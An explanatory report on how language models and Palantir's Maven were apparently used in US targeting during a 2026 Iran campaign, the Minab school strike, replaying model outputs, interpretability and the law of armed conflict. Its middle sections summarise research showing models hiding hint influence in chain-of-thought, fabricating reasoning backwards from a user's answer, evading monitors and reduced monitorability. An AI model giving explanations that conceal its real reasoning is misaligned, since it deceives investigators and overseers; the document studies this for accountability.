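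In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 people in the invasion of Iraq. Because far fewer people take part than before, an investigator has far fewer witnesses, and the stored record matters more.

Language models came later and work through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which gives users assistants that answer questions, a tool for analysing documents they upload, and a no-code tool for building functions that call a model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An officer can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it in a second or two, but checking a paragraph that condenses thousands of detections takes much longer.

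### What is on record about Claude and Grok

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there. The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February, and in March the government had to acknowledge that it was still using Claude in the war, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026).

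The main sworn statement is a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, about Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It comes from a lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP brought against xAI over air pollution from the gas turbines that power its data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) draws on the declaration in asking the court to dismiss the case. According to the department's lawyers, Grok, working through Maven, enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours.

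Stanley's own sentence seems to have had a different subject, since Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*, quotes it as beginning "MSS (Maven Smart Systems) frontier workflows". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models, so those workflows could have used Grok, Claude or both. Stanley credited Grok with "greatly increased operational efficiency" and listed targeting among the missions it supports. He also named more ordinary work, such as report writing, logistics and medical supply, according to Fields (2026), in *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out that he did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently, and a report on Spill notes that he gave no specific dates. The government was arguing that xAI's power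 supply was vital to national security, so it had a motive to make Grok's part sound large.

Another official's account seems to conflict with the Justice Department's. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" before its dispute with Anthropic, and that Maven had moved off Anthropic "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). CSIS, writing after the war began, also said Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions up to that point. If only Claude was available in Maven in the first days of the war, Grok can't have enabled those strikes. Grok may have been added later in the campaign or used for supporting work elsewhere, but no public document settles the question.

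### Whether the models proposed targets

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". His statement could be true whether or not a language model suggested what the humans should decide about.

Several unnamed people familiar with the operations told CNN that tools such as Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Unnamed former officials and contractors told the BBC that analysts fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven to language models to identify targets and write summaries for their superiors. Relaying the BBC's report, Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* adds that Claude remained in use until about the end of September, which contradicts Michael.

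The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Klare (2026) goes furthest, writing in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have Maven and Claude generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance, but he names no source for this.

Some of this disagreement is about wording. If a model flags a building as a possible depot and an officer opens a target file on it, one reporter may call the building a point of interest and another a potential target. Either way, the officer looked at the building because of the model's answer, so an investigator would need that answer.

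### What outsiders know about Maven's logs

Palantir has advertised since 2023 that AIP creates a secure digital record of what people and AI do on the platform. Maven handles detection, choice of weapon and strike order in one system, so it could in principle store the whole sequence. This was much harder when staff moved detections between eight or nine systems.

The public descriptions of Maven do not say whether its record includes the full text given to a language model, the documents the model drew on or the version of the model. They also do not say how long the record is kept, who can read it, or whether it shows which sources an officer opened before approving a target. The officials investigating the strike on a school in Minab considered whether an AI model was to blame, but the people who told The New York Times about this did not describe what evidence the officials had used.

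The model's developer apparently sees little of this. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude played a part in the Minab strike, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. In February, a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had already doubted Anthropic's claim that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model.

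### What a replay needs

Suppose an analyst asks a language model which buildings in a district probably hold weapons, and the answer names building 137, the invented building from the earlier examples. Months later, an investigator wants to replay the answer. The analyst's question was only a small part of what the model received. The software had put a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. It had also searched the databases and pasted the passages it found into the prompt. The model may also have used tools, such as a program that counts vehicles in a video, and received their results as text.

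| What the investigator needs | What may have changed for building 137 |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's new model ranks the building lower |
| System prompt | "List every possible depot" has become "list probable depots" |
| User prompt | Nobody kept the exact wording, which mentioned only depots |
| Retrieved documents as they stood then | Someone has corrected the four-year-old entry |
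| Tool results | The vehicle counter found 14 lorries then and finds three now |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes less likely words more frequent |
| Serving software | An update adds up the model's numbers in a different order |

The retrieved documents are the easiest of these to lose, because staff are supposed to correct databases, and a correction can overwrite the text the model retrieved. An investigator who reruns the question after the entry has been corrected may get a harmless answer and conclude that the model did not cause the error. The record therefore has to include a copy of the retrieved passage, or the database has to keep its earlier versions.

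Replaying an answer from the Iran campaign in March 2026 would probably require the version of Claude that Maven used at the time, but the Pentagon has since removed Claude from its classified systems. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That promise does not clearly cover the special versions it makes for government customers.

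Some of Claude's replacements would be easier to preserve. According to Clubic, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so the Pentagon can store its own copy.

### Eighty answers to the same question

Even with all seven items, the replay may produce different text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

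In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

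The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such additions for every token. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the chips split up the sums. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and it then generates the rest of the answer from a different text.

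An investigator would probably rerun the query on a lightly loaded server, long after an analyst received the original answer from a busy server in the first days of a war.

The researchers then rewrote the software so that it added numbers in the same order no matter how many requests came in. All 1,000 answers were identical, but the new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual software. A military that wants exact replays has to be using the slower software already when the event happens, because switching it on afterwards doesn't recover the order of the original sums.

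Without such software, an investigator can still replay the prompt many times and count how often the recorded answer recurs. If the analyst was given building 137, that answer was typical if 970 of 1,000 replays also name it, and unusual if only 30 do. In both cases the investigator still needs the original text, because the officer acted on it.

### What an exact replay leaves unexplained

If a replay matches the recorded answer word for word, the investigator knows that the record is complete and that nobody altered the answer, but not why the model named building 137.

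The investigator can again test whether the database entry mattered by removing it from the stored input, which doesn't require looking inside the model. If the answers vary, the investigator has to compare many runs. For example, if the model names building 137 in 940 of 1,000 runs with the entry and in 310 of 1,000 without it, the entry mattered a great deal.

Such tests become less reliable as the prompt grows. If two reports both describe the building as a depot, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither affected it. Testing every combination of 40 documents would take about 1.1 trillion runs. Investigators therefore have to guess which combinations to try, and they can test only the factors they think of.

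A War on the Rocks commentary cites an American strike in Kabul in 2021 that hit the wrong target. Reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, and armed forces improve their procedures by learning from such reviews. The commentary argues that a system which nominates targets "by a route no one can follow" breaks this process. Deletion tests recover part of the route, but they can't show which assumptions about lorries arriving at night went into a model's answer.

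### Reasons the model writes for itself

Many current models write a chain of thought before answering. Reading it seems a simpler way for an investigator to find the reason for an answer, but this would help only if the text faithfully reflects how the model reached that answer.

Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one of six kinds of hint about the answer. In one kind, the user said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and in another, the answer was hidden in the question's formatting code. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers knew that the hint had influenced it, and they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

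Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. Both rates were lower on a harder set of questions. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were also longer, averaging about 2,060 tokens compared with about 1,440 for faithful ones, so an officer who trusted the longer explanations more would have been wrong to do so.

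For building 137, the hint might be a remark in the analyst's question, such as "the battalion thinks this is a depot". The model could name the building because of that remark and then write three paragraphs about lorries, roof size and road access. Even if each statement were true and easy to check, the officer would not learn that the model had repeated the battalion's opinion, and might count the answer as a second source.

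The experiment has limits. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may have to write out its reasoning to solve a long problem. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that chains of thought reveal much more when the model has to write out its reasoning. Combining evidence from 40 documents may require this, but agreeing with an opinion in the prompt does not. The models Anthropic tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

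Newer models may be harder to trace. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reduced monitorability, which means that its chain of thought gives observers less information about what it is doing. Michael said that month that Maven users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, but he did not say which versions. OpenAI and Anthropic also often show their commercial customers only a summary of the chain of thought. If Maven stored only such summaries, investigators would not see the full chain of thought.

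### Following one computation inside the model

Researchers can also look for the reason in the computation itself. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. People can rarely interpret single numbers inside a network, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network that expresses the same computation through about 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in six. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features had activated which others on the way to the answer. They then tested the graph by suppressing or adding features in the original model and checking whether the answer changed as expected.

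One of the prompts was the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the total at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in six plus a number ending in nine gives a number ending in five. Together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added six and nine to get 15, carried the one and added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which is the one taught in schools. The model had presumably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but had learned its own way of doing them.

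Another example is closer to an analyst's work. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not work out the cosine, but it wrote down 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Tracing showed that the model had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. Anyone reading the written steps would have taken them for an independent check of that answer.

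For building 137, such a trace might show that the word "depot" in the database entry had activated features for military stores, and that these features, not the lorries, had led to the building's name. Deletion tests leave that question open. The trace would not show whether the entry was correct.

However, the method often fails. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and even then the graph captured only part of the computation. They also took as given which earlier words the model attended to at each step, so the graph did not explain why it attended to them. In Maven, that could be the most important question, because the investigator wants to know why the model used this database entry and not a newer report that contradicted it. Anthropic's researchers have since begun to trace attention too. Research on the internal workings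 of language models continued in 2026, including work by Gurnee and colleagues in July, but no public account describes anyone tracing an answer from Maven.

Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A prompt with 40 intelligence documents could have tens of thousands of words. Even at three hours per answer, tracing one answer for each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran would take 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour working days.

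Nobody could do that before a strike. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision, though individual decisions may get more time because teams work in parallel. But Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, which is about 14 seconds per strike. Tracing can therefore only be a tool for investigators, who would use it on a few answers that had led to serious harm or on a random sample.

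### Who could trace an answer on a classified network

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) warns that operators may receive nominations without understanding how a system produced them, and that secrecy makes decisions even harder to reconstruct afterwards. On a classified network, the things an investigator needs are also held by different parties.

A model's developer has the parameters and may have the researchers and tools to trace an answer. It normally doesn't have the prompt or the retrieved documents, because they are secret. It could send staff with security clearances to work on government premises, but it would be examining its own product, possibly while expecting a lawsuit.

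Palantir, as the integrator, knows how Maven assembles a prompt, which documents it retrieves and what the platform records. If Palantir has access to the stored data, it is well placed to replay answers and run deletion tests, which require only running the model. To trace the computation, it would also need the model's parameters, which the makers of closed models guard closely. Palantir also has a reputation to protect. Sankar publicly disputed a report that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before the Minab strike, while deferring to the investigation's final report.

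The military owns Maven, controls the classified data and can order its staff to keep records. If Maven used an open-weight model, the military would also have the parameters and could use the tracing software that Anthropic released for such models in 2025. It would still have to train a substitute network for that particular model and hire some of the few people who can read the resulting graphs. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary put Maven under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley leads and whose job includes spreading the system's use. An inspector general or another body outside that office would be more independent, and so a better choice to run the investigation.

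To trace an answer from a closed model, the military would need the developer's help, which it could require in the contract before analysts start using the model. Tracing Claude's answers from March 2026 would require help from Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon in court six months later.

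## What went wrong in the targeting of the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The reported cause was an outdated American database entry that still described the site as military roughly a decade after the building had become a school. This resembles the invented case of building 137, which software nominated as a target because of a four-year-old database entry.

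The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the US government has not accepted responsibility. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations.

### The strike and the number of dead

According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed*, the school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once belonged to that base. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. After bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of the strike, teachers phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. Pupils were still waiting when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. The reporters could not verify how many hit the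 school. Hindustan Times reports that officials told Bloomberg two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it.

The most detailed count of the dead comes from Airwars. The Associated Press reports that the group spent months reviewing open sources and identified 157 people: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

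Iranian state media settled on a death toll of 168. The Associated Press treats this as the total, but Cohen, in the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports 168 children and 14 adults killed. The lower total is more plausible because it matches the top of Airwars' range. Other published figures include at least 165, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and over 170, from Klare.

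### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the military's main target database, had labelled the building a legitimate target because it was originally part of the naval base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building acquired bright paint, playgrounds and a fence separating it from the base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says satellite images also showed a separate entrance and sports markings. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

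In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

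Accounts of what the analyst found differ. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, while Bloomberg's sources spoke of changes at the site. The difference matters because, according to military experts interviewed by Albergotti, staff would have removed a known school from the target list. A note about a new wall would only have been a reason to look again.

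The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images. If so, their age does not explain the mistake, because images from about 2019 would already have shown the fence and the playgrounds. Whoever used them either did not look for signs of a school or trusted the label more than the images. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without updating the database.

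### Warnings, haste and three dozen people

Futurism, citing The New York Times, reports a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from the DIA's outdated data. Cohen's sources say that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

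Bloomberg's sources said that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, which left staff only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. But the short schedule explains only why nobody caught the error that week. Albergotti reports that the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, so analysts could have rechecked the entry in any of the previous ten years.

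Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) summarises an article by Diane Marie Amann and other legal scholars, which cites Bloomberg's description of a chain of "roughly three dozen people", including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, with high confidence throughout that the building was military. If 36 people had checked the building independently, and each had a 90% chance of missing the error, all of them would have missed it only about 2% of the time. More likely, they all started from the same label, so the later reviews raised confidence without providing new evidence.

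If commanders were bypassing warnings, it is hard to see how confidence could have been high throughout. Perhaps the commanders saw general warnings about old intelligence, while the reviewers below them saw only a firm classification. Amann and her co-authors raise the more serious possibility that one or more people in the chain knowingly relied on data that was years out of date.

Other safeguards were optional or depleted. Under American doctrine, commanders may skip target vetting, the step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it in this case. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could also have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had.

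Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site, according to a Bloomberg report in The New Indian Express. Hegseth had also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress ordered in 2022. The cuts stopped its work updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date before the cuts. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general also reported losses of staff and data systems for assessing civilian harm.

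### Whether AI contributed

Pentagon investigators reportedly concluded that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery contributed to the attack. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times.

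Both statements could be true, because staff may have counted on a check that Maven did not perform. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike, Palantir built new tools to review intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people might have missed. This suggests that the February version did such checks poorly or not at all.

Earlier accounts blamed people. Gizmodo reports that officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. The Washington Post (2026) likewise attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, wrote that analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. An automated internet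 search might have found the school, but somebody would have had to set it up and connect its results to the target list.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed Project Maven in its early years, also put the responsibility on people. The Decoder reports his view that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

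These accounts show convincingly that the false label came from human work, but AI could still have affected what happened next. It could have proposed the school as a target, raised its priority, or given reviewers false confidence by not flagging the error. Using AI could also have encouraged commanders to plan more strikes than their staff could properly check.

The public record does not settle whether AI helped to cause the strike. The Decoder writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Even if Claude did create targets, the school may have come from the older list. No public document shows what Maven displayed about the building, how highly it ranked the target, or whether a language model summarised the intelligence. The finding of over-reliance is unpublished,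 and it concerns how staff used Maven more than what the software computed.

### What different records would have shown

| Account | What it could have shown about Minab | What investigators appear to have had |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Maven's general accuracy, and whether it checks the age of its data | Unknown |
| Explanation of the computation | Perhaps that Maven relied on the military label | Unknown |
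| Provenance | When the label originated, who last checked it and against which images | The old label, the analyst's note of 2019 and the age of the images |
| Decision record | Who saw the warnings, what else they saw and who approved the strike | Interviews with service members; unknown whether they had logs |

Air Force Times mentions the Minab strike alongside Maven's accuracy rate of about 60%. A model card would contain such a figure, but it measures how well Maven recognises objects in images, and the school was a fixed building that the military had already classified. Maven's much lower accuracy in bad weather is also irrelevant, because the sky over Minab was clear that morning.

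A card could also have stated that Maven does not check whether intelligence is current. Central Command staff would then have had less reason to expect a warning about outdated intelligence, and might have arranged a separate check for all 1,000 targets, including the school.

If Maven did nominate or rank the school, a faithful explanation of its output might have read "IRGC facility, according to the target database". That would have described the computation accurately while misidentifying the building. An officer could have found the explanation reassuring because it cited an official source. To dispute it, the officer would have needed to know when the label originated and what had changed since.

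For this reason, the history of the data can matter more than the model's computation. If Central Command had replaced Maven with a clerk who copied every IRGC facility from the database onto a list, the school would still have been on it. Researchers who traced every step inside a neural network would have ended at the same false entry, but an analyst could have corrected that entry in minutes by comparing it with a recent photograph of the site.

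A useful provenance record needs more than a single date. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the label, so a "last reviewed" field might have shown a recent year and made the entry look reliable. The record should give separate dates for the original classification and the latest image, and state what each reviewer compared. It should also include contradicting notes from other systems, such as a link to the 2019 note, which would have been more useful than any of the dates.

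The argument holds less well if Maven had access to the analyst's note or to a recent image and gave it too little weight. Investigators would then need to know how the software handled the conflicting information, and the computation would matter as much as the data. No public account says whether Maven could search the tool that contained the note.

Provenance also helps only if people act on it. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders had warnings about the age of the intelligence and bypassed them. How unreasonable that was depends partly on the number of warnings, which is not public. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and an analyst needed an hour to recheck each one. Fifty analysts could have rechecked them all in one eight-hour day. A command planning a large war could probably have managed that, or struck the other 600 targets first.

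A decision record would show whether the commander who approved this strike saw a warning about this building or only a general notice about old data, and whether the commander asked anyone to recheck the target. Without such a record, investigators have to rely on the accounts of the people involved, which proved unreliable in the USS Vincennes case. Investigators did interview service members about Minab, but the public accounts mention no Maven logs, saved screens or approval times. The investigators may still have had such records, since the officials who described the inquiry had no need to list its evidence.

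### What the Pentagon has not released

Within a week of the strike, analysts finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. Their work indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all relevant imagery and other intelligence. This review almost always follows a notable strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered one for Minab. A US official said the Pentagon intended its formal investigation to replace the third stage. One of the sources objected that both could have gone ahead at the same time and that the review could have served as evidence.

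The same sources offered a political explanation. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. One source said leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want a repeat.

The investigators examined the work of the DIA, Central Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and analyses satellite images, The New York Times (2026) reported. A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted findings in April. Central Command has kept them since and restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, even though the findings might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran. The US official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years.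 After the Kabul strike of August 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Albergotti reports that more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 to ask how much the military had used AI in the strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the Minab attack as a war crime. In July, lawmakers called for the Pentagon to release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and some two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what had gone wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a recurrence. More than 70 Democrats wrote again on 8 October, pressing Hegseth to answer questions about civilian casualties.

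Trump told Fox News in the summer that he did not think "there can be a conclusive report". He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

In September 2026, before the Pentagon had published a conclusion, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its non-binding, 18-page report examined Minab and a separate strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times. The finding concerns the attack rather than the software, and it does not include the missing record of how the Americans chose the target.

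In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 24 November, Banner and Backbone reported that the Pentagon had still not released it.

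A House draft of the next defence authorization act would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon said the investigation was unfinished. The act was stuck in the Senate as of 10 November, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

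## Whether the law of armed conflict requires reasons for a machine's output

No treaty on armed conflict mentions explainability, and the states that negotiated at the UN in September 2026 left the word out of their final text. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) found no explicit ban on weapons with opaque AI, whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. If an army has to give reasons for nomination 137, the invented building in a town, that duty must come from older rules written for human decisions.

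Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but its core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind them as customary law. Different duties apply before, during and after an attack.

| Moment | Duty | What the duty calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Review a new weapon, means or method of warfare (Article 36) | Model documentation, including test results |
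| During an attack | Do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm (Article 57) | Evidence about this target, and the reason for the software's output if the case rests on that output |
| Afterwards | Investigate, prevent a repetition, and hold people and the state responsible | A decision record, and often the reason for the output |

### Article 36 and the system as a whole

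Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This is a question about a type of weapon. Kwik and Van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket used in the Yugoslav wars. In 2007, the international tribunal in The Hague regarded it as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. The judges could conclude this from the rocket's general performance, without knowing why any particular rocket landed where it did.

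Reviewers of the system behind nomination 137 would similarly need the information in a good model card, such as the system's 78% precision in towns. They could approve the system on the condition that units use it in towns only with a second source. A commander can follow such a rule without understanding the neural network.

Opaque models make the review harder because nobody can test a system on every scene it might encounter. Kwik and Van Engers compare the problem to an exam in which students have to show their working. If heat maps of the test images keep highlighting the road instead of the vehicle, reviewers have reason to doubt that the test results will hold where there are no roads. Reasons for individual outputs are therefore useful evidence in a review, although Article 36 does not require them. The law also sets no minimum accuracy. Kwik and Van Engers want states to consider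 what standard, possibly a numerical one, they would accept for opaque AI.

An Article 36 review may miss the worst problems with decision-support software. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Israel's Gospel and Lavender could in principle pass such a review, because the problem is less their design than the speed and volume of their use. For example, reviewers might find that a system nominates buildings accurately enough for an analyst to check, but the army might then give each analyst 100 buildings a day.

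A system's use can also change after the review. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and cite Maven's move from video analysis to targeting. They believe such a change should trigger a new review, and that models which keep learning may need repeated reviews. They also recommend requiring explainability from the design stage, because they consider a model ill-suited to military decisions if nobody can examine its reasoning.

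### Article 57 and the reasonable commander

During an attack, the attacker has to consider the particular building. Article 57 requires the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide, so they could do far less to verify their target than staff assessing a building that has stood in the same place for years.

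Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Dorsey (2025) explains in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that this standard allows for the commander's training, experience and situation, but compares the decision with that of a hypothetical reasonable commander in similar circumstances. A commander who honestly believed that building 137 was a depot could still have acted unlawfully if the belief was unreasonable.

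Model documentation helps determine whether a commander acted reasonably. A commander who has read that 22% of the system's nominations in towns are wrong cannot reasonably treat a nomination there as certain to be correct. It is also unreasonable for a commander who knows that the depot database is often out of date to rely on an entry without asking how old it is.

The standard could also let an army reduce its officers' legal exposure by buying worse software. If an officer could have seen the entry's age by clicking on it, failing to click is hard to excuse, but if the software hid its sources, the officer can say that the information was not available. The text of Article 57 does not settle this problem. One answer is that the duty of constant care covers military operations generally, including preparing for them, so an army that could have had a system with visible sources should not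 benefit from choosing one without them.

Additional Protocol I also requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. The treaty sets no probability at which doubt begins, but if 22 of every 100 nominations in towns are wrong, there is some doubt about each of them. If building 137 is a house, the nomination alone would hardly justify an attack.

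### Whether "must verify" means "must know the model's reasons"

Scott Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, makes the best-known case that commanders need to understand the reasons for the software's output. He points out that law relies on explanations. Police officers have to justify arrests, judges write opinions, and the legality of an attack often depends on whether the attacker's account of it is true.

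He then applies this to the rules on attacks. On distinction, he accepts that AI may often identify targets more accurately than people, but sees a problem with civilians who join the fighting, because they lose their protection only while they take part. Under an American naval handbook, combatants are to make an "honest determination" from the facts available, and commanders cannot base one on facts they do not know. On precautions, he argues that a target is difficult to verify without knowing what information led to its nomination and how the system weighed that information.

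Kwik and Van Engers argue that complicated tasks on changing battlefields push developers towards machine learning, which makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee and explain. In their view, many duties depend on commanders being able to foresee what a weapon will do, so fully opaque weapons make these duties harder to fulfil at every stage. They conclude in their introduction that such weapons are inconsistent with states' obligations, but in the final section they say only that one could argue this. The more cautious claim seems right, because people can learn from thousands of tests what a system will do without knowing why.

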